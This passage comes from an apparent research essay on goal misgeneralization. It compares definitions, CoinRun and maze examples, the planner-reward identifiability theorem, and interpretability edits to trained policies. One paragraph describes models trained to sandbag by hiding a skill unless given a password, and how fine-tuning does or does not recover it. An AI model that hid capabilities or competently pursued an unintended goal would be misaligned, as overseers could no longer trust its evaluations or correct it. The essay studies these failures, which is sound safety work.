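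These results support the view that much of the tuning of language models brings out skills they already have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) states this view strongly, citing earlier findings that training after the initial stage adds little to what a model can do. Its method uses no human labels, so it can hardly have taught the models the answers, yet it matches or exceeds tuning with human supervision on a variety of tasks.

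If most cases fall into two groups separated by orders of magnitude, any sensible threshold would lie between them, so the lack of an agreed one matters less. But *Bits That Count* identifies only the predominant kind of learning in a run, so some runs may be mixtures. The evidence also comes from language models, which gain many latent skills from their initial training on huge amounts of text. A network that has only played CoinRun has far fewer, so a little tuning is more likely to teach it something new. Donoway and colleagues also define EDL for labelled examples, so applying it to a game-playing policy would require labels of some kind, such as the moves an expert would make in each situation.

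A failed tuning test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because fine-tuning can fail to bring out a skill the model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a skill unless the user gave a password. Their summary reports that fine-tuning was the best of the methods they tried for bringing out the skill without the password. But in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning some similarly locked models recovered little of a skill the experimenters knew was there.

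### Where the definitions disagree

Armstrong and colleagues offer a third definition. *R* is the intended reward, *R′* is some other reward, *E* is the set of training environments and *E′* the set of shifted ones. A policy that maximizes expected reward under *R* is written π<sup>*R*</sup>. A policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if some *R′* exists for which

π ≈ π<sup>*R′*</sup> ≈ π<sup>*R*</sup> in *E*, and π ≈ π<sup>*R′*</sup> ≉ π<sup>*R*</sup> in *E′*.

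The policy therefore behaves like a maximizer of *R′* everywhere, but like a maximizer of *R* only in training. The ≈ sign allows for approximate maximizers, which is necessary because their standard agent sometimes got stuck in front of monsters before it reached the right-hand end. They don't specify how close the match must be, or whether it applies to the policy's actions or its score.

The formula also doesn't exclude an *R′* that rewards the policy for whatever it does. Taken literally, it would therefore count any well-trained policy that breaks down after a shift as goal misgeneralization. Armstrong and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they introduce the formula by saying the agent continues to act capably. Langosco and colleagues guard against this problem by comparing the goal with a device, and Shah and colleagues do so by requiring a non-trivial task.

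The table applies each definition to the same cases. "Yes" means goal misgeneralization.

| Case | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin, but quick tuning would make it a coin-seeker | Yes | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin, and quick tuning would not help | Yes | No, capability failure | Yes, approximately |
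| Sphere agent gets stuck when its view is flipped | No, if a device predicts it better | No, capability failure | Yes if *R′* can be anything; no if it must be a recognizable goal |
| Wolf-or-husky classifier detects snow | Unclear | Yes, if quick tuning would make it recognize the animals | Yes, if each image counts as a one-step environment |

The last case is an image classifier that other researchers deliberately trained on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It labels an animal a wolf if the picture contains snow and a husky otherwise. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. They interpret some medical classifiers the same way, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and one that predicted pneumonia more often for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

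They list the capability in all these cases only as "image feature detection". That is too broad to satisfy their own first condition, because a network can detect snow and rulers without having any feature that distinguishes a wolf from a husky. A tuning test would use a small set of pictures of wolves on grass and huskies in snow. If the tester retrains only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a label, the test closely resembles the flight-booking example, because the features stay fixed and only the weights applied to them change. Success with a few pictures would suggest that the network already had features that separate the animals. If retraining the whole network took about as many pictures as training a new one from scratch, the original failure would be one of capability.

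Langosco and colleagues wrote their definition for reinforcement learning and consider the two kinds of failure hard to separate in classifiers. In reinforcement learning, they say, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. A classifier's label doesn't affect its next input, so there is no such environment for it to understand. "Label snowy pictures as wolves" could also equally be a goal or a rule that a device follows. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* had the same difficulty. One offered an image classifier's mistake as a pure capability failure, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately".

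Whether the definitions agree about the CoinRun agent depends on whether it could have reached the moved coin, which neither Langosco's group nor Shah's measured. This question does not arise for some agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals favour the same behaviour throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, training can produce an agent that is robustly capable at pursuing the wrong one. The agent in the proof has a correct model of its world, separate from its goal, so replacing the goal should be enough to make it do the intended task, as with the flight-booking assistant. Replacing the CoinRun agent's goal may not be enough, because its training never required it to tell the coin from the wall.

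The argument for the added requirement is that it separates failures with different remedies. An agent that can already collect displaced coins needs a correction to what it pursues, while one that can't recognize them first has to learn to do so. The argument against it is that the distinction is motivated by safety, and the harm comes from what an agent competently does, whether or not it could have done something better. A sphere agent that couldn't find the right order would follow the anti-expert just as skilfully and collect the same penalties. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the looser definition, calling a failure goal misgeneralization when the policy keeps enough capability to pursue the proxy.

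## Why behaviour alone does not fix the division

To classify a failure as a wrong goal or lost competence, a tester has to decide what the policy is pursuing and which of its actions are mistakes. Behaviour alone does not settle either question. An agent that runs past a coin to the end wall may be trying to reach the wall, or it may be trying to get the coin and be very bad at it.

The CoinRun experimenters conceded in June 2021, in a discussion of terminology that accompanied their first results, that robustness doesn't divide cleanly into capability and objective if goals are defined purely by behaviour. Their own result had two readings. Either the agents had failed to learn the general capability of pursuing a coin, or they had learned to get through levels and were using that skill to reach the end. The experimenters found the second reading more natural, but they did not claim that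 the behaviour ruled out the first.

### How two properties collapse into one

The argument starts from Hubinger's definition, under which a capability-robust policy performs well on its behavioural objective, the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. But it is unclear how perfect inverse reinforcement learning should treat a policy's mistakes.

Suppose we infer a policy's objective from its behaviour and count nothing it does as a mistake. The inferred objective may then just restate the policy, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. By this standard, an agent that falls into every chasm is also perfect. No policy can be incompetent, so every failure counts as a failure of the goal. Anyone who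 knew such an objective completely would already know what the policy does in every situation, so describing the policy as having a goal would tell them nothing more.

Judging competence by the training objective also leaves no pure capability failures. An agent that dies in the first chasm earns no coins, so it lacks capability. But the objective recovered from its behaviour isn't "get the coin", so it has the wrong goal too. By the same reasoning, every incompetent policy has a wrong objective.

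The other option is to let the inference correct for mistakes. A policy could then count as pursuing the coin even when it falls short, as the two-axis picture requires. But this requires deciding what counts as a mistake. If an agent always takes the upper of two platforms when the lower one is quicker, it may be planning badly, or it may have acquired a preference for high platforms. The experimenters thought it very unclear how to tell a bias from an odd preference. Inferring the objective from training levels alone doesn't help either, because many objectives fit the policy's behaviour there but imply different behaviour on new levels.

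### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They were concerned with AI systems meant to serve a person's preferences, which might have to infer those preferences from the person's behaviour even though people make systematic mistakes. Their proof covers any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so it applies to trained policies too.

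"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits a policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner contains all the competence and all the flaws in how the policy pursues the reward. A planner-reward pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

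Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal if the planner is unrestricted.

Watching the policy for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the observer knows what the policy does in every state. Amin and Singh had shown that observing an agent in enough environments can remove every ambiguity that affects behaviour, but only if the agent acts optimally. Without that assumption, there is a further ambiguity that may remain however many environments the observer sees.

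Not knowing the right reward can also lead to poor performance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result about an assistant that has no information about which reward it should maximize. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have under any reward.

### One policy, three descriptions

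A simplified version of CoinRun illustrates the theorem. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and chooses once between left and right. In layout A the coin is at the right end, as it was in training, and in layout B it is at the left end. The agent goes right in both.

| Description | Reward | Planner | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent seeker of the wrong thing | 1 for the right-hand end, 0 for the left | Takes the action with the higher reward | Right | Right |
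| Incompetent seeker of the right thing | 1 for the end with the coin, 0 for the other | Takes the best action for layout A, whatever the layout | Right | Right |
| Perfect anti-optimizer | 1 for the left-hand end, 0 for the right | Takes the action with the lower reward | Right | Right |

In the first description, the agent has the wrong goal but no lack of skill. In the second, it has the intended goal but acts as though the coin were always on the right. Moving the coin can't distinguish these two, because an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end and one that wants the coin but always looks for it there will make the same choices wherever the coin is. In the third, the agent wants to go left but always goes the wrong way.

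With two layouts and two options in each, this world allows only four policies. Each policy perfectly pursues exactly one of four goals: reaching the end with the coin, the end without it, the right-hand end or the left-hand end. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each goal, so there are 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256, possible planners. For any given goal, 64 of them produce "right, right". An observer who thought all 256 planners equally likely, and all four goals equally likely, would therefore learn nothing about the goal from the agent's behaviour and would still give each goal a probability of one quarter.

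Now suppose the observer assumes that the agent picks the better action but slips 10 per cent of the time. The behaviour "right, right" then has probability 0.81 if the goal is the right-hand end, 0.09 if it is the coin, 0.09 if it is the end without the coin and 0.01 if it is the left-hand end. With equal priors, these are also the posterior probabilities of the four goals. The observer has good grounds for diagnosing a wrong goal, but those grounds depend partly on the assumption that slips are rare.

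If the observer instead treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the right-hand and left-hand ends tie at one third each, because an agent that aims left but nearly always picks the wrong move behaves like one that aims right and rarely makes a mistake. Orseau and colleagues also averaged over error rates, and their method would have this problem in any world with two options. Their grids had four moves, so a mistake could take several forms and a goal was easier to tell from its opposite.

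### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible pair

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then exhibit three degenerate pairs, each of which reproduces any policy π while saying nothing sensible about what it is for:

- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
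- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these degenerate pairs needs a program for π and a few extra lines. Any compatible pair also yields a program for π, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, and the degenerate pairs are about as short as a compatible pair can be. This holds for reasonable programming languages, but a contrived one could encode the sensible pair as the single character "0", making it shorter than every other pair.

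Simplicity also fails to distinguish a planner-reward pair from its negated version. Negating the reward and making the planner minimize where it used to maximize produces the same policy, and adds only a couple of minus signs to the description. The competent seeker and the perfect anti-optimizer in the corridor are related in this way, apart from a constant added to the reward.

Those parts of the argument have proofs, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They support the conjecture mainly with evidence about people. A sensible account of someone's preferences has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree with each other,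 and sometimes with themselves, about which choices are rational.

A critic of the paper replied that the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra material, so they would be slightly longer. The critic added that the same argument would apply equally to physics, where a theory could have empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

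Armstrong answered that the sensible pair also contains information about which actions are biases and how bad they are. Unless that information follows from the policy in some simple way, a program for the pair must be longer than a program for the policy alone. He thought the comparison with physics failed because physicists want to predict what happens, whereas someone who knows a policy can already predict what it does. Splitting the policy into goal and skill is a separate step.

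The critic's possibility seems more likely for trained policies than for people. The shortest description of the corner-seeking mouse's behaviour across thousands of mazes might well be "find a path to the upper right corner", with a few exceptions. Even then, this pair would be simpler than the degenerate ones only by the length of the code that wraps it into them, and no simpler than its mirror image. Armstrong remarked that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place.

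### Limits on how a policy can go wrong

Limits on the planner can make it possible to choose between explanations again, as the 10 per cent error rate did in the corridor. Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't come from observation alone. People routinely judge one another to be irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

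Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried several such limits. They simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence that their moves would succeed. The researchers modelled the demonstrators' planning with a neural network and fitted both the network and the rewards to their behaviour.

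They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out many strange planners but not the anti-optimizer, which can be just as consistent. So they also assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and built this in by first training the planner network to imitate a perfect agent.

The score for an inferred reward was the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred one. For the perfect demonstrator, the method scored 88.5 per cent with the near-optimal starting point and 2.6 per cent without it. Yet the version without it predicted the demonstrator's moves better when the walls were rearranged, getting 72.4 per cent correct against 63.6. Its planner and reward together described the behaviour well, even though the reward was nearly worthless on its own. A tester who predicts a policy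 accurately may therefore still have separated its goal from its skill incorrectly.

A wrong assumption about how a demonstrator plans can be as bad as no assumption. One demonstrator chose noisily, taking better actions with higher probability. The researchers recovered 8.5 per cent of the reward when they assumed that it planned perfectly, and 90.7 per cent when they assumed the right kind of noise.

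They also tried learning the planner from tasks in which they knew the demonstrator's reward, then using it to infer rewards in other tasks. This recovered 89.5 per cent on average across all 12 demonstrators. CoinRun testers could similarly train agents on levels with the coin in varied places, confirm that these agents go for coins, and study how they fail. Using those errors to interpret a suspect agent's failures would still assume that both agents make mistakes in the same way, and their different training might well mean that they don't.

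For some systems, the limit takes little work to identify. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* described a robot that searches for movements that score well on a reward its engineers wrote down. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search may be too weak to find a good plan. This is a familiar problem in robotics, where many planners start from a rough path and improve it by small steps, so they can fail if the first path is bad. An observer who assumed perfect planning would infer a different reward from the one the engineers wrote and would call the robot misdirected. The commenter thought this went too far and that it is more natural to call the robot incompetent.

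The difference between the two descriptions is more than a matter of ordinary usage. Both fit every move the robot makes now, but they imply different effects from an upgrade. If the engineers give the search more time, the robot should do better on the reward they wrote, but someone who believes that it already pursues some other reward perfectly has no reason to expect that improvement. The CoinRun agent is a harder case because nobody wrote a reward into the trained policy, and nobody has shown that it contains a search that more time would improve.

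### What else an observer can find out

Another commenter asked how two axes are useful if a policy can't be split into a planner and a reward. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out the split only when it is based on behaviour with no additional assumptions, and that in practice people have additional information "all the time". They can often tell a capability failure from a goal failure by fine-tuning a model or changing its prompt.

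Fine-tuning adds evidence that the theorem leaves out, since π records what the finished policy does in every state but not how the policy would change with further training. This evidence is still open to interpretation. Suppose training on a hundred extra levels turns an agent that seeks the wall into one that seeks the coin. One tester may conclude that the training replaced the goal and left the skills alone. Another could say that the agent's goal was always the coin and that it has stopped looking in the wrong place. Fine-tuning shows that the agent needed little further training to behave as intended, which matters to anyone who has to repair it, but it doesn't show whether the planner or the reward changed.

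A new prompt, by contrast, is just another input. The model's response to it is already part of π, and the theorem holds even for an observer who has tried every prompt. Real observers have tried very few, so new prompts and environments are useful to them, but only when combined with some assumption about competence.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he does have them. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

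Suppose someone shows Alice Bob's hand before she decides whether to call. If she wants money, she should call when her cards are better than his, and if she wants Bob to win, she should call when they are worse. Her choice then shows which goal she has, provided that she acts sensibly on what she sees. If she reliably did the opposite of what served her goal, an observer would infer the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that her method of deciding would also distinguish the cases, since one version of Alice works from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. Using that evidence requires looking inside the system and knowing what its parts represent.

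Armstrong argued that what people say about their goals is also behaviour, and that treating it as honest and well informed is another assumption. He was replying to a commenter on the exchange about simplicity, who observed that people say things like "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising now instead of watching television", which seems to report a goal and a failure to pursue it.

### A spectrum with different ends

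In response to Hubinger's definitions, Rohin Shah doubted that there is a sharp line between capability robustness and goal robustness. He expects performance to improve smoothly with more computation, more data and larger networks, so he prefers to put less weight on the division and ask instead how a model will generalize. Developers have to get the behaviour they want on the training distribution and then make sure that the model never behaves catastrophically elsewhere. A description of the model's goal is useful insofar as it helps predict that behaviour. This approach also covers a policy that skilfully carries a tangle of habits into new situations but no longer does what anyone wanted, and which may have no goal that an observer could state briefly.

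The CoinRun experimenters adopted his view in their discussion. They placed failures on a spectrum. At one end are policies whose skills don't carry over, and at the other are policies that use intact skills for something else. They admitted that the boundary was ill defined but thought the two ends were qualitatively different. The sphere-visiting agent supports them, since the same network got stuck when its view was flipped but skilfully followed a bot that led it wrong, and the difference is clear without a theory of planners. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice found the cheese in one part of a maze but missed it elsewhere, and these belong somewhere in the middle.

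A tester who uses a spectrum doesn't have to put those mice in one category or the other. But a spectrum is a single line, with no obvious place for a policy that pursues the wrong goal badly, which Mikulik's plane can accommodate. To place a failure on the line, the tester also still has to judge how much of the behaviour is skilled, and that means asking again what the skill is for.

A reviewer of Hubinger's definitions raised a different problem, about the phrase "performs well". No-free-lunch theorems imply roughly that no policy beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible environment. Any game in which jumping over a saw saves the character has a conceivable counterpart in which jumping kills it. An agent can therefore perform well off the training distribution only if something limits how far the new conditions may differ from those in training. The reviewer guessed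 that Hubinger might mean an agent that keeps learning, or one that recognizes unfamiliar conditions and fails gracefully.

Claims about capability robustness are therefore incomplete unless they specify a range of shifts. The CoinRun agent stays competent when the coin is moved, but nobody has claimed that it would if the left and right buttons were swapped. Two testers can agree about everything the agent does and still disagree about its competence if one is thinking of moved coins and the other of swapped buttons.

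The range of situations considered matters for people too. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. In Hubinger's scheme, an agent with acceptable goals and capability robustness acts acceptably, so this researcher must lack capability robustness. The reviewer couldn't say in what sense, since the researcher might be excellent at the job. If capability robustness requires never making a disastrous mistake in any new situation, hardly anyone has it.

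### How finely to specify a goal

Dennett's intentional stance is a way to talk about goals without claiming that the policy contains any. Rajcic and Søgaard present it as a level of explanation that an observer turns to when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or its design. For a CoinRun agent, a physical explanation would describe currents in a chip, a design explanation would describe what each layer of the network computes, and an intentional explanation would be "It is heading for the end of the level." On this account, a reason is the best explanation someone could give for an action, and several reasons can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context. "Move right" and "go to the wall" explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until Langosco's group made the wall permeable.

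Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that anyone who takes this stance can no longer claim to measure an objective property of the system. The part of their argument most relevant to diagnosing failures concerns what they call granularity. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would chase a replacement. More broadly, they find no general method for telling a goal that consists of *n* conditions from one that consists of the same conditions and one more.

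Adding one condition to a policy's supposed goal can turn a capability failure into a goal failure. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese whenever the cheese is in the left half of a maze and fails whenever it is in the right half. If the mouse's goal is "get the cheese", it is competent only on the left, but if its goal is "get the cheese when it is on the left", it is fully competent and has the wrong goal. Further conditions can reclassify its remaining failures one at a time, until the goal is to do whatever the mouse does. The collapse argument uses this objective, and each step towards it can look like a reasonable refinement.

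A tester can stop this series by accepting a new condition only if it improves predictions on levels that weren't used to choose it. A condition that fails this test only describes past mistakes. "When it is on the left" may pass, and would then describe something stable about the mouse. But the condition may still not be part of the goal, since a mouse that can't see the right half of the maze would behave the same way.

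At the opposite extreme, a system can be so limited that its choices make no difference to a goal, and its behaviour is then no evidence that it has the goal or is skilled at pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so whatever it does is the best it could do. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it runs, so seeking the hole looks the same as wandering about.

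Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than try to measure their goals. This avoids having to choose how finely to specify a goal, but a tester who has watched a thousand simulated runs still needs a reason to expect similar behaviour in the next situation. A goal such as "it goes for the corner wherever the cheese is" provides that reason. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a simulation may not match how people later use these systems. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

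### Relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary

Armstrong describes the planner-reward pair as a version of the intentional stance. Dennett uses the stance to predict what an agent will do, while Armstrong uses it to find out what a person prefers, so that a machine can satisfy those preferences. Armstrong does not regard the split between planner and reward as a natural fact about the world.

Some splits are still better than others. Once testers have fixed a range of shifts, a model of mistakes and a level of detail for goals, the verdict depends on what the policy does, and a tester can get it wrong. In the corridor, with a slip rate of 10 per cent, the agent went right, which made the probability that its goal was the right-hand end 81 per cent. If it had turned left for the coin in layout B, that probability would have been 9 per cent, and the probability that its goal was the coin would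 have been 81 per cent.

Whether a failure counts as lost competence or a wrong goal depends partly on the purpose of the diagnosis. If a CoinRun agent can't recognize coins away from the wall, an engineer who has to retrain it can call that a capability failure, while someone deciding whether to release it can call the agent competent but say it has the wrong goal. They can both be right, because they are making different predictions about the same agent.

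The verdict does become arbitrary when assumptions that suit the same purpose equally well give different answers. The CliffWorld policy of MacDermott and colleagues is close to such a case. It pursued the intended reward with occasional random moves, but a different goal fitted its behaviour better than the intended one. A tester who knew only the policy's moves would have no more reason to attribute them to a wrong goal than to random error. Data on how such policies err when their goal is known would give the tester a reason to prefer one explanation.

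## Whether a trained network holds its goal apart from its skills

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to observers who see only what a policy does. Someone who can also inspect and change the policy's internals has more evidence. If one part of a network sets the goal and another works out how to reach it, it should be possible to change either part without changing the other. Designers build such parts into some agents, but in others experimenters have to search for them.

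### Planners with separate parts

Goal and skill are easiest to tell apart in a planner that learns two models. The transition model, *p*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>), predicts the next state from the last state and action. The reward model, *p*(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>), predicts the reward for a state. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one such agent, called PlaNet. PlaNet estimates the current state, generates many possible sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way. It uses these totals to improve its plan before it acts.

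Suppose a planner like this controls the mouse in the cheese maze, and its reward model gives a high value to the upper right corner instead of the cheese. If its transition model is often wrong about walls, the mouse will get stuck and reach neither, but with a better one it will reach the corner nearly every time. Ngo and colleagues conclude that improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures but could increase goal misgeneralization, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The designers would have to change the reward model to correct the mouse's goal.

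Even in PlaNet, the reward model and the transition model are not fully independent, because both use the same estimate of the current state. If that estimate leaves out the cheese, the reward model can't assign it a value and the transition model can't predict whether the agent will reach it.

Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives another reason to doubt the split between goal and skills. Zhao studies agents that plan by proposing intermediate states to aim for on the way to completing a task. Sometimes they propose a state they can't reach. In one game the agent collects a sword and a shield, so once it has the sword it can't reach a state in which it has only the shield. An agent that aims for that state anyway behaves erratically, which Zhao calls delusional planning.

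Zhao's remedy is an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach each target. It learns from the rule

*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s′*, *g*)

where *s* is the current state, *s′* the next state and *g* the target. *D* is 0 once the agent has reached the target and infinite if the episode ends first. Estimates for unreachable targets therefore keep growing, and the planner can reject them. The evaluator has to see such targets in training, so only half of its examples pair a state with a target from the same episode. A quarter use targets from other episodes of the same task, and the rest use targets that the agent's own generator proposes.

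Zhao argues that rejecting unreachable targets reduces both capability and goal failures. Judging whether a target is reachable draws on capability because it depends on what the agent can do in new conditions. An agent that judges this well is also less likely to favour a problematic target. The thesis reports that rejecting unreachable targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

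The argument works for targets that are wrong because the agent can't reach them. But the end of a CoinRun level and the corner of the cheese maze are easy to reach, so even a perfect evaluator of this kind would not rule them out. The thesis makes a stronger case that an agent's intermediate targets depend on its skills. Skipper, one of the agents in the thesis, estimates the reward for travelling between proposed states under its current policy and picks the best route. If it gets better at crossing some part of the map, it may choose a different next target even though the task's reward hasn't changed. An experimenter who alters a skill and sees the agent head somewhere new therefore has to check whether the final goal has changed or only an intermediate target.

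### A test with two kinds of edit

A network trained without separate models might still keep its goal apart from its skills. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. A single network could do this implicitly, and they leave open to what extent existing networks do.

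Two kinds of edit would together show that the network's goal is cleanly separate from its skills: one that changes the destination but leaves path-finding intact, and one that damages path-finding but leaves the destination the same. The experimenter takes the same measurements before and after each edit.

| Measurement | After a clean goal edit | After a clean skill edit |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals at the old destination | Fall to the accidental rate | Fall |
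| Arrivals at the new destination | Rise to about the old destination's former rate | Stay at the accidental rate |
| Episodes that reach neither | About the same | Rise |
| Path length on arrival, compared with the shortest path | About the same | Rises |
| Direction of travel | Mostly towards the new destination | Still mostly towards the old one |

The skill edit has to be mild, because the experimenter can't tell where an agent was heading if it can no longer move. The experimenter also needs to try a random edit of the same size, to see how often any disturbance would have the same effect, and to move the real object, to see how well the unedited agent can reach the new place.

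### The cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to edit the goals of a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 region in the upper right corner. They first watched it in about 5,200 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. The mouse it controlled reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Using three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the walking distance. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. However, a network with a single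 goal that traded off cheese against corner according to distance would make much the same choices.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but also something else.

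They then set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. The redirection was only partial, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to a chosen square. Averaged over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-move probabilities rather than rates of reaching the square. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would follow a 10-step path without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time, although it might still arrive by a detour. Real cheese drew the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

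It is also unclear whether this edit changed the goal. The channels record where the cheese is, so a false entry could redirect a mouse whose goal has not changed, just as moving the cheese would. The equivalent in PlaNet would be altering the state estimate but not the reward model. Another of their edits has the same ambiguity. They recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this difference while the mouse was choosing its moves. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, but the network often acted as if no cheese were there.

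A similar edit for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and combining it with the cheese edit produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it seek the corner less. If each difference controlled how strongly the network pursued a goal, we'd expect adding and subtracting it to have opposite effects. All these edits aimed to change where the mouse went, so they don't show whether its path-finding could be damaged separately.

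### Choosing between keys

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends the maze work to the Procgen game Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four items in each arm. The agent still went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials.

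Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent the agent to the green key in 94 per cent of trials. It must therefore have kept its ability to reach an item in at least those trials, although paths in a cross are simple. This is much closer to a clean goal edit than the maze result. But if the items always kept the same arms, the edit might have selected an arm rather than a key. Swapping the items would rule this out. The best rates for the other items were 75 per cent for the red key and 50 per cent for the gem, both from edits to earlier layers. With the largest changes, the agent more often collected nothing.

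The network responds to all four items with the same channels, not a separate component for each, and the activation level differs by item. These levels also rise during a normal game as the agent collects things. Raising them artificially therefore imitates a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. The agent may still be following its usual order from the wrong starting point, in which case the edit changed its record of progress and not its goal. The thesis does not firmly explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

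The thesis also used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a layer's activations. Probes on the third layer identified the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy and the direction of the next move with 63.6 per cent. Three layers later, the figures were 76.8 and 67.3 per cent. The thesis concludes that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to get there. The results show that information about the target fades, but they are weaker evidence that navigation starts later, because probes on the third layer already predicted direction almost as well as those on any other layer.

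### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made edits that come closer to the other half of the test. Their CoinRun network failed about one level in 200. They found features in one of its layers that responded to particular objects, then changed its weights by hand to make it blind to either saws or enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent.

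| Percentage of levels failed because of | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

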